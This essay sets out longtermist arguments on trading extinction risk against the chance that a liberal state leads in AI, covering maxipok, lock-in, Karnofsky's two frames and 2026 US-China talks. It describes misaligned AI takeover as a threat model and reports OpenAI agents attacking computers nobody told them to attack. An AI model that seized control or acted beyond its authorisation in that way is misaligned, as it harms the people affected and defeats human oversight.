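# Extinction risk and the values of the state that leads in AI: the longtermist comparison

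## The question and the ideas it rests on

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that could do most of the work people now do, including scientific research. The country that builds it first may gain unusual power over what happens next. Some measures that would help a liberal state lead in AI would also make disaster more likely. A liberal state here means one with contested elections, civil liberties and legal limits on its rulers. Suppose a policy raises both the chance that such a state leads and the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Should someone who cares equally about all future people support it?

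In a hypothetical case, a democratic government is considering letting its AI companies skip a year of safety testing. Its advisers believe this would raise the chance that a liberal state leads from 60% to 70%, and the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 11%. Most people would decide by considering jobs, alliances and the safety of those now alive. For someone who also counts the people of the far future, the stakes on both sides are far larger, because a catastrophe may prevent all later generations from existing, and which state leads may determine what kind of government those generations live under. The answer depends on how likely catastrophe is, how likely a liberal state is to lead, how likely the leader's values are to last for good, and what share of the future's value would be lost if authoritarian values lasted instead.

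### Longtermism, catastrophe and lock-in

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in today's most important decisions. A longtermist assessing an asteroid-tracking programme, for example, counts both the people an impact would kill and everyone who would otherwise have lived after them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, defines strong longtermism as the view that long-run effects are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. A wide variety of moral theories lead to strong longtermism, not only utilitarianism.

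Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out, as it would if terrorists released an engineered virus that killed everyone. Existential catastrophe, a wider idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and any permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential. A collapse after which the survivors never rebuilt science or cities would qualify, even if humanity survived for another million years.

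Misaligned AI takeover happens when AI systems with goals that no human intended gain lasting control, whether or not humans survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligent AI that strips humanity of power and creates a nearly worthless future, but keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas. This outcome is an existential catastrophe even though humanity does not go extinct.

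Lock-in occurs when civilisation enters a state, such as rule by a particular set of values or institutions, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. One example would be a world government that no later generation could amend or overthrow. Early decisions about the legal rights of digital beings, or about who owns resources beyond the Earth, might also be locked in if AI gave the winners the means to enforce them indefinitely.

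The leading state is the one whose government or companies first build AI powerful enough to shape world affairs decisively. No state holds that position yet, but the United States would gain it if American companies kept their present lead for long enough. A state can lead in this sense without ruling over anyone. A decisive strategic advantage is a larger lead, big enough to let its holder dominate every rival. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has this sort of lead in mind when he warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Chinese projects could become able to "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)".

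Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, quotes that passage in *The Race to What?* (2026) and objects that a better AI model does not by itself produce minerals, factories, drones or trained soldiers. He gives a more specific example of a large lead, in which one country can attack another's weapons and infrastructure through computer networks and the victim cannot detect the attacks, counter them or recover. A lead of a few months on a standard test is far smaller, but people often treat the two as equivalent in public debate. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a narrative, common among American policymakers, in which whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) wins.

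### Why tyranny falls on both sides

Under Bostrom's definition, existential risk and values overlap in the opening choice. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists a stable global totalitarian regime that the world never escapes as one way humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe without dying out. The definition requires only that a loss be permanent and drastic. Such a regime is permanent by description, and the loss is drastic if the regime also destroys most of what people could have achieved and enjoyed. A policy that lowers the chance of permanent world tyranny therefore lowers existential risk, which counts in its favour even under "maxipok", Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

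The definition leaves unclear how large a loss counts as "drastic", though. An authoritarian order might govern forever, censor its critics and jail some of them, and still oversee trillions of lives well worth living. That world would have permanently lost part of its value but not nearly all of it, so it might or might not count as an existential catastrophe. It is safer to compare extinction, misaligned AI takeover and authoritarian lock-in as separate outcomes. A careless race could cause either of the first two whichever state leads, while authoritarian lock-in might destroy anything from a small share of the future's value to almost all of it.

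The two dangers are also linked because which state leads may change the odds of an accident. Amodei claims that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will run risks of misalignment that American companies are carefully preventing. If he is right, a liberal lead protects against both dangers, and the opening choice is less painful than it looked. Bauschard replies that Amodei treats AI as barely controllable when he writes about the technology and as an obedient tool of the state when he writes about China. That is not quite fair, since the passage about China allows for Chinese systems going wrong. Amodei's confidence in the American systems is the weaker point, because the same essay uses an incident at OpenAI as its main warning and adds that similar but milder incidents have happened at Anthropic.

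### Caution and competition

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described much the same tension in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He estimated about a two-in-three chance that AI able to automate most scientific and technological work would arrive this century, and he expected an explosion of new technology to follow. He set out two frames for deciding how to respond, "caution" and "competition".

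The caution frame is about how the transition happens. Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI as the worst possibility, in which AI systems spread through space pursuing their own objectives and push humans aside or kill them. He ranks what he calls adversarial technological maturity only a little higher. In this scenario, people keep control of their machines, but rival countries or coalitions have AI systems, or digital people living in computers, that can copy themselves without limit, and each side rushes to expand before the others do. The rush could end in war or leave one person and that person's copies in permanent control of much of the galaxy.

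Negotiation and governance would be better. States might agree in advance, for instance, on how many digital people each may create and in which region of space. Reflection ranks highest. In this scenario, the world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people work out together what future they want. Karnofsky borrows this idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, who calls it the "long reflection". Karnofsky grants that the ranking is not absolute, since a world run by people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse than misaligned AI.

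The cautious person ranks permanent tyranny one step above the bottom, and thinks that haste and mutual suspicion help to bring it about. Countries that suspect one another of planning such a takeover may also attack early to prevent it. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if they believed that American companies were nearing AGI.

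Under the competition frame, the main thing is who makes the decisions. If the new AI appears first in one country, that country's government will decide how to regulate the technologies that follow, and the people who run the leading companies will also have a say. So it matters whether the government is authoritarian, whether it understands the risks, and whether it would use its position to entrench the power of one group. Karnofsky admits that he doesn't feel great about any government on that last point.

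Cautious people and people in the competition frame give conflicting practical advice. The cautious would build trust between the great powers, perhaps with an AI counterpart to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from rival states have discussed how to avoid war. They would also discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI research. People in the competition frame would welcome the investment if it went to less authoritarian countries, or to laboratories whose leaders seemed wise, and they often favour a more adversarial foreign policy. They would tend to see a large public investment in American AI as protection, while the cautious would tend to see it as reckless. But a cautious person might favour faster development now, to give one country a long enough lead to take time for safety later.

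Karnofsky feared that the competition frame would attract more support than it deserved. He thought people get more excited about beating villains than about avoiding an impersonal accident, and are too sure that they know who the villains are. Speeding up AI also pays well and is fun to work on, whereas misaligned AI sounds like science fiction. These are good reasons to expect a bias, but they would hold just as well if the competition frame were correct, so they can't be used to decide how much weight it should get. He argued more directly that misaligned AI and adversarial technological maturity seem much worse than the other transitions and both have a real chance of happening. Even so, he put "serious weight on both frames" and remained quite uncertain which was more important.

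Karnofsky thought a great deal depended on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to build AI systems that don't end up with objectives of their own. If alignment is easy, powerful AI will probably do what its owners want, and the main question becomes who owns it. If it is very hard, winning by rushing may benefit no one. Karnofsky pointed to an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some respondents gave less than a 5% chance that alignment failures would drastically reduce the value of the future and others gave more than 95%. While the disagreement lasted, he recommended work that helps in either case, such as technical research on alignment or efforts to make a country's government more thoughtful and its values more inclusive. He thought such efforts were far more reliably good than helping that country get ahead.

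### The situation in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments now discuss the dangers of AI while they compete to lead in it. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, however, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in 2026 after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with an alarming ability to break into computer systems. In late September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry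 welcomed the dialogue and asked for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that such limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Three days before the meeting,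 however, the US government had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, and the Chinese government objected. The next meeting was due in Miami in mid-December.

Trump has refused to slow American development. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said in September, a remark that Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) contrasts with Amodei's call for restraint. Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Amodei also wants an American lead, but he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. He proposes outside evaluators working inside each leading company,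 then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. That coordination ranges from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But Bauschard reports that he thinks democracies acting without China can slow down only by the length of their lead.

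How much room this leaves depends on how far Chinese progress relies on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if Chinese companies could not follow so closely. They can now train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American laboratories have already proved, so they would have less to follow if the Americans slowed down. On this analysis, limits on computing power or on the use of AI in AI research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer testing might leave the gap unchanged, or even widen it. These are one analyst's estimates for two scenarios, with caveats, but they suggest that a government can sometimes be more cautious without giving up the lead to its rival.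 However, delaying release does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, so the measure that best protects the American lead may do little about an accident before release.

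## The philosophical argument for putting survival first

Whether a government should give up part of its lead in AI to be safer depends partly on how much worse extinction would be than bad government. The best-known longtermist argument for putting survival first was originally about how fast technology should advance.

### From astronomical waste to maxipok

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, if an advanced civilisation settled it. He assumed about 10¹³ stars, each able to power computers that carry out 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the computers could run about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time, and a century's delay would mean losing about that many possible lives. He also gave a lower figure, based on ten billion biological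 humans around each star, for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person. Even on that figure, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worth living, which seems reasonable for a civilisation able to travel between stars. He also assumes that a life counts as much in a billion years as it does today, and as much in a crowded universe as in an empty one. The last two assumptions don't have to hold exactly. Someone who discounts the future a little, or who values variety as well as numbers, could still count the delay as an enormous loss. So could someone who cares about friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness.

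Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although all this at first seems to favour building new technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could delay settlement by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of the chance of having it is worth as much as ten million years of it. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point, and should make reducing that risk "priority number one, two, three and four". According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, later writers usually use Bostrom's phrase to mean the value lost if humanity's expansion into space fails or goes badly, rather than the value lost by starting late.

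In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for anyone acting out of impartial concern for others. But his comparison with delay doesn't establish that rule. Safety matters more than speed in that comparison because delays are short compared with the life of a galaxy, whereas a bad government that is locked in removes part of the value of every future year. On Bostrom's own arithmetic, making every future year 5% worse would do as much harm as a delay of 50 million years. To get from *Astronomical Waste* to maxipok, we also have to assume that people can do little to make the future better or worse except by preventing existential catastrophe.

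### Existential impact and trajectory impact

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, who wrote *Beyond Existential Risk*, reject that extra premise. They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which the person wastes the time or money instead. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person does x, and Kx is the expected value of the future if there is no catastrophe. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. If we count a future after catastrophe as worth zero, the gain from doing x is PxKx − PbKb, which is equal to:

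(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The left-hand term is the action's existential impact, which is the value it adds by changing the chance of existential catastrophe. The right-hand term is its trajectory impact, which is the value it adds by making the future better if there is no catastrophe.

MacAskill and Assadi use the formula to show how following maxipok could do harm. In their example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. This would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If a future without the world government is worth 100, forming it has an existential impact of +1 and a trajectory impact of −5, which leaves the future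 4 points worse in expectation. Under maxipok, governments should still form it, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

The numbers are invented, and if the loss had been only half a percent, maxipok would have given the right answer. But the example has the same structure as the AI race, in which the safer choice may also make authoritarian rule more likely. The example shows that someone who cares only about the long-run future can have reason to accept a higher risk of extinction.

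MacAskill and Assadi then ask what would have to be true for maxipok to be good advice. They restate it as a claim about the decisions that matter most for the long-term future. In this version, an action that does, say, 90% as much good as the best one available also achieves about 88% of the greatest possible existential impact, so nobody can do nearly the best thing while neglecting existential risk. The main defence of the claim is Dichotomy, their name for the premise that the future will almost certainly be either extremely good or nearly worthless, and that no action can move it anywhere in between. If Dichotomy is true and people can change the odds of a nearly worthless future, preventing catastrophe is nearly the only way to improve the future.

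Bostrom has similarly written that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously. If Dichotomy is true, an authoritarian world can't be worth half as much as a liberal one. Either it eventually becomes about as good, in which case it hardly matters who leads, or it is nearly worthless and counts as an existential catastrophe.

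### Would every surviving civilisation do about equally well?

One argument for Dichotomy is that good societies tend to converge. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. If so, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might eventually achieve 90% of it.

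Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator who rules everyone. The dictator might discover what is morally best and not care, or might suspect that moral arguments would be persuasive and avoid hearing them. The future would then depend on what this one person happened to want, and could turn out well, badly or anywhere in between.

One economic reply is that people's selfish wants are fairly easy to satisfy, so a very rich person gains little from a second palace. If that person cares even slightly about doing good, and doing more good never loses its appeal, almost all their extra wealth will eventually go to good causes. In symbols, the person's utility is f(x) + g(y), where the benefit f from selfish spending x levels off, while the benefit g from moral spending y keeps rising in proportion to y.

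But some selfish wants don't level off. A ruler might want to live as long as possible, or to keep collecting star systems for their own sake. Competition for status can also use up unlimited resources, because many people can each want to be the richest person alive. Even what a ruler spends for moral reasons may go to the wrong cause, such as building more and more temples to the ruler's god.

These objections seem strong to me for a locked-in dictatorship, but they leave open whether freer societies would converge. If open debate leads people towards better values, the convergence argument no longer shows that the leading state's government is unimportant. It would instead be a reason to worry about a state that suppresses debate, since its society could stay mediocre when it might have improved under another government.

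Another argument for Dichotomy is that there is a limit to how good a future can be, and that most surviving civilisations would come close to it. On one such view, the value of an outcome is V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ), where v₁ to vₙ are the wellbeing of each person who ever lives, and f always rises with total wellbeing but never passes a ceiling. In one possible future, a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, without war or environmental destruction. MacAskill and Assadi would not exchange this future for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better, however good the better world was, and a ceiling on value would explain why.

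However, the ceiling would have to be at just the right height, low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it but not so low that the world is near it already. Otherwise extinction would no longer forfeit an enormous future. A ceiling also makes the right choice today depend on how happy ancient peoples were and on how many happy aliens there are, which seems absurd. And if the universe already contains a very large population, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises almost in a straight line, so someone who believed in the ceiling would act much like someone who didn't.

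The worst problem is that misery doesn't seem to have a similar limit. A world of beings in excruciating pain seems about ten times worse if it contains ten times as many of them. If there is a low limit on how good happiness can make a future, but no limit on how bad misery can make it, the worst futures are vastly worse than the best ones are good. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so on this view even a tiny chance that someone fills them all with suffering would make human survival bad in expectation. Promoting extinction might then be one of the best things to do, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

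A third way to defend Dichotomy is to claim that the best use of resources is enormously better than almost any other use that people are likely to make of them. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources "valorium". If only pleasure matters, valorium might be a computer that generates as much pleasure as possible per joule. If the claim is true, a civilisation that filled space with valorium would be extremely good, and almost any other would be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi test a precise version of the claim, that ordinary good uses of resources are on average less than a thousandth as valuable as the best ones.

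Valuable arrangements of matter can be rare among all the possible ones and still be likely, because people can set out to make them. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, but carmakers produce them routinely. The direct evidence on whether the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would have given up most of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments around his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. However, people perceive light, sound and weight on a roughly logarithmic scale, and pleasure may work in the same way. In MacAskill and Assadi's straw polls, people generally wouldn't accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long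 life of the best possible experiences. But people didn't evolve to be happy, and the respondents may have just wanted not to die or been unable to imagine what such experiences would be like.

MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this claim. Even if it is true, the leading state's values could still matter a great deal. Suppose a future led by a liberal state has a 2% chance of putting resources to their best use, and a future led by an authoritarian state has a 0.2% chance. Both futures would probably be disappointing, but if nearly all the value comes from the best use, the expected value of the authoritarian one is about 90% lower.

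### Divided futures and uncertain theories

MacAskill and Assadi also have two objections to Dichotomy that apply whatever the argument for it. One is that different groups may divide up the future. If several groups settle space and each keeps its own territory, some may use their resources superbly while others waste them. The future could then achieve any fraction of the greatest possible value, depending on how much each group owns. Slightly increasing the share held by groups with better values would slightly improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

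This objection is strongest if only a few groups take part. With millions of groups, good and bad territories might average out to much the same result whatever people did now, and humanity's survival until the division would matter most. A race between two powerful states, with perhaps a few others behind, is much closer to the case MacAskill and Assadi have in mind.

The other objection is that nobody knows which of these theories is true. If someone gives some credence to a theory on which futures are all-or-nothing and some to a theory on which their value varies smoothly, the combined forecast will include many futures of middling value. A defender of Dichotomy can answer that the stakes may be so much higher on the all-or-nothing theory that it should dominate the decision. But this answer requires comparing amounts of value across moral theories, and philosophers disagree about how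 to do that and whether it even makes sense.

The answer also leads to a regress. If a theory on which the best uses of resources are a thousand times better deserves extra weight, then a theory on which they are a hundred thousand times better deserves even more, unless it is at least a hundred times less likely. The same goes for a theory on which they are ten billion times better. We know so little about the subject that it seems unreasonable to distinguish so confidently between the theories' probabilities, but without such distinctions the expected value of the future is larger than any finite number.

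Maxipok may still be a good rule of thumb, since a rule can be useful without being right every time. It may also be easier to coordinate around than the alternatives. The American and Chinese governments could agree that they don't want everyone to die much more easily than they could agree about which values should last forever. But a rule of thumb is most useful when people can't estimate the effects of their actions. If a government's advisers have estimated both the extra extinction risk and the gain in the chance of a liberal lead, it is better to compare the two directly.

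Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the longer paper, lists the balance of power between democratic and authoritarian systems among the things longtermists might try to influence. It places this under "grand challenges", meaning events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

### How much extra risk is a liberal lead worth?

A simple model, made up for this reference and not taken from the literature, puts the two sides of the race on one scale. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability p and leaves the future worth nothing. If there is no catastrophe, a liberal state leads with probability q, and the future is then worth 1. Otherwise an authoritarian state leads. There is then a probability L that its values are locked in, in which case the future loses a share d of its value. If they aren't locked in, the future is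 again worth 1. The expected value of the future is:

(1 − p)(1 − (1 − q)Ld)

Now suppose that a policy raises the chance of a liberal lead by Δq and the chance of catastrophe by Δp. It breaks even if the expected value is the same before and after:

(1 − p − Δp)(1 − (1 − q − Δq)Ld) = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − q)Ld)

Solving for Δp gives the largest rise in the chance of catastrophe that is worth accepting:

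Δp = (1 − p)ΔqLd / (1 − (1 − q − Δq)Ld)

The numerator is the benefit of the policy. A liberal lead improves the future only if there is no catastrophe, an authoritarian leader's values would otherwise have been locked in, and those values would have made the future worse. The denominator is the expected value of a future without catastrophe under the policy, which any added risk endangers.

In the opening example, p is 0.10, q is 0.6 and Δq is 0.1. The table gives the answer for four combinations of L and d.

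| Probability of lock-in (L) | Share of value lost (d) | Largest rise in p worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.14 percentage points |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 percentage points |
| 1 | 1 | 12.9 percentage points |

The advisers in that example expected the chance of catastrophe to rise from 10% to 11%. If lock-in has a 30% chance and would cost 5% of the future's value, the government should keep the year of safety testing, because the extra risk is about seven times too large to justify skipping it. If lock-in would cost half of the value, skipping the tests is narrowly better, raising the expected value of the future from 0.846 to 0.850. In MacAskill and Assadi's terms, the existential impact is then a loss of about 0.009 and the trajectory impact is a gain of about 0.013. Skipping the tests breaks even when L times d is about 0.11, so with a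 30% chance of lock-in, d would have to be about 0.36.

A government unsure about L and d can use its average estimate of their product, which makes unlikely but terrible cases important. Suppose its advisers are 90% confident in the first line of the table and give a 10% chance to the last, in which lock-in is certain and destroys everything of value. Their average is just over 0.11, which is enough to justify skipping the tests. So two advisers who agree that the most likely authoritarian future would be only slightly worse could still recommend different policies if they disagree about how likely the worst one is.

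A d of 1.5, as in the third line, describes a future so bad that it would be better for nobody to exist. Most authoritarian governments wouldn't create such a future, but a cruel one with absolute power over enormous numbers of people might. The next two sections discuss the likely size of d and then the evidence on L.

In the model, p also does not depend on who leads. If authoritarian developers would take less care, a liberal lead would also make everyone safer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 8% if a liberal state leads and 13% if an authoritarian one does, which averages 10% when q is 0.6. Raising q by ten points then lowers the overall risk by half a point, before counting the policy's side effects. In the first line of the table, this would increase the largest acceptable rise from 0.14 to about 0.63 percentage points. The leader's carefulness can therefore matter more than its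 values when d is small. A liberal lead would instead raise the risk if the liberal state were the more reckless one, and a race could make both states less careful, as the later section on game-theoretic models explains.

The model favours liberal states in other ways. It gives the same value to every future that a liberal state leads, although a liberal state could also lock in bad values. For example, it might mistreat digital minds that can suffer, or its leaders might use AI to stop holding elections. Racing could make this more likely if it led the government to concentrate power. The model also assigns zero value to misaligned AI takeover, although some AI systems might create a future with a little value and others one with a great deal of suffering. Changing these assumptions could shift the answer considerably, so the figures in the table are best used to see which disagreements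 matter, not to decide how much risk a real government should take.

### If only some people count

This argument assumes that it is a loss if future people never exist. Total utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, accept this. People with person-affecting views usually don't, because they hold that an action is bad only if it is bad for someone, and that nobody is worse off for never having been born.

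Bostrom considers this objection in the same 2003 paper. On a person-affecting view, he says, sudden extinction would be bad mainly because it would take perhaps 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive. He puts this loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it is very important but not the only priority. People alive today would gain little from the settlement of space unless medicine advances very quickly.

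But medicine might advance very quickly. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to say there is less than about a 1% chance that some people now alive will survive to enjoy such a future. If that future would let them live for billions of years with greatly expanded minds, even a small chance of reaching it could be worth an enormous amount to them. They would then want technology to arrive sooner, because more of them die of old age with each year of delay. On this view, safety no longer automatically comes before speed. A government that skipped a year of testing might save some citizens who would otherwise die just before a cure for ageing arrived.

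Person-affecting views also give less weight to the harm done by authoritarian rule. Almost everyone in the far future will exist only because of who happened to meet whom and when. If a different state had led, different people would have been born, so hardly anyone in the far future would be made worse off by the change of leader. These views therefore count mainly the effect on people alive now, for whom a dictatorship that lasts 50 years is nearly as bad as one that lasts forever. On this view, L should stand for the chance that such a government lasts for a human lifetime, which is much higher than the chance that it never ends, and d should stand for how much worse it would make the lives of people alive now.

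An intermediate position helps the other side more. Someone might think that it isn't bad if future people never exist, but that if they do exist, it matters how well they live, whoever they turn out to be. Extinction would then be bad mostly for the people it killed, while a permanent tyranny would be bad for every generation that lived under it. A person who thought this would accept a much larger risk of extinction to avoid tyranny than the table suggests. The objection that future people don't count can therefore favour either side, depending on whether the person doubts that it matters whether future people exist or doubts that it matters how well they live.

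### If the future stays dangerous

Bostrom's argument also assumes that the future will be long. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, points out that people who think humanity is in great danger now should hesitate to assume this. If the danger continues, civilisation probably won't last long enough for preventing one catastrophe to do much good.

In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. If a government reduces this century's risk by a fraction f (from 20% to 18% if f is one tenth), the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v/r, counting this century as well as later ones, so the reduction is worth fr × v/r = fv. For a given f, this benefit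 is the same whether the initial risk is high or low, and it can never exceed the value of one century.

Thorstad tries several changes to rescue the claim that preventing catastrophe has astronomical value. If each century is better than the last, preventing catastrophe is worth more, but the gain is much larger when the risk is low. If value rises with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20%, and nearly 50,000 times as much when it is 0.2%.

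The most promising change is to assume that humanity is in a short "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, the one-tenth cut is worth 16 centuries, but if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will be over by Monday, it makes sense to spend heavily on getting through the weekend. If it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

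Thorstad doubts that humanity will become safe so soon. Carl Sagan hoped people would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds the arguments for this weak. Greater unity between countries, for example, would give each government more people to protect, but China and India each already have over 15% of the world's people, so their concern about extinction could grow less than sevenfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they do on clean air, until the risk becomes tiny. Thorstad replies that new technology, not consumption, causes most of the danger, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

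However, Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one body able to manage every risk. This possibility matters most here, and it is close to what lock-in would involve. A stronger case for permanent lock-in therefore weakens the case for assuming that the danger will continue forever.

Continuing danger makes little difference to the choice between survival and values. If civilisation is likely to end within a few centuries, extinction now destroys less, but an authoritarian government also has less time to do harm. Both sides of the break-even formula shrink in the same proportion, so the largest acceptable rise in p stays the same. However, both concerns should then count for less against the interests of people alive today.

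The exception is if the leading state affects how dangerous later centuries are. On Thorstad's simplest model, a civilisation with a risk of 0.1% per century can expect about 1,000 more centuries' worth of value, and one with a risk of 0.2% can expect about 500. A government that left its successors with the higher risk would halve the expected value of the future, even if daily life was just as good. Concern for later risk might favour a liberal state, whose critics can point out dangerous mistakes in public, but it might equally favour a more controlling state that was better at keeping weapons away from terrorists.

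### If nobody can predict the long-run effects

Some people doubt that present decisions have predictable effects on the far future. The Roman Empire was powerful, but a Roman general would have had no idea whether winning a battle would make life today better or worse. A person who thinks we are in the same position might set the expected value of Ld close to zero, since an authoritarian lead now could produce a better civilisation in ten thousand years as easily as a worse one. But the effect of extinction is easy to predict, because if everyone dies, there will still be nobody alive in ten thousand years.

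MacAskill and Assadi discuss a related view, which they call persistence scepticism. It holds that the effects of everything short of extinction, including world wars and global dictatorships, will eventually disappear. They point out that this view would support a narrower rule than maxipok, under which we should maximise the chance that the civilisation humans started survives in some form. If misaligned AI killed everyone and then spread through space, a civilisation that began with humans would still exist, so the narrower rule would give no reason to work on preventing this outcome. Someone who wants to prioritise preventing misaligned AI takeover over preventing authoritarian rule therefore can't rely on the claim that only extinction has lasting effects. They have to accept that the values of whoever takes control may last, at least when an AI takes control.

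MacAskill and Assadi reject persistence scepticism because they think AI could make institutions last indefinitely. They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, though this is their own judgement, and a later section covers the evidence. But a government could be confident that the leading state's values will be locked in and still not know whether helping its own country to lead will produce better values. If winning is as likely to corrupt a liberal state as to preserve it, the expected gain is zero, however long the result lasts.

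The same problem affects efforts to prevent catastrophe. A reader commenting on Forethought's summary objected that we don't know whether slowing AI down reduces the risk or whether it is safer to press on and solve alignment before less careful people build a dangerous system. The reader went too far in concluding that this made most of the discussion pointless, but it does mean that Δp could be negative. A policy that made a liberal lead more likely and catastrophe less likely would involve no trade-off. A government that prefers survival on grounds of predictability needs some confidence that its safety measures work. It is easier to be confident that a particular test catches a particular fault than to be confident about the long-run effects of winning a race.

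### Preventing catastrophe without longtermism

A government doesn't need to accept any of these claims about the far future to have reason to spend much more on preventing catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley argue for this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, using the same kind of cost-benefit analysis that the US government applies to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates to calculate that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together carry at least a 17% risk of such a catastrophe over the next century. If the risk is constant, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

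They then consider a ten-year programme of better vaccines, early warning of new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least a tenth of a percentage point, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the benefit is about $1.27 trillion. Even if the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion. About 80% of it goes to Americans who are already alive. Their best guess is that the risk would fall by half a percentage point, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

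The figures depend heavily on Ord's estimates and on a judgement about how well the programme would work, and neither is easy to check. But the conclusion holds even if the risks are much lower than most longtermists believe, and it doesn't depend on counting people living around other stars, simulated people or anyone born after about 2100.

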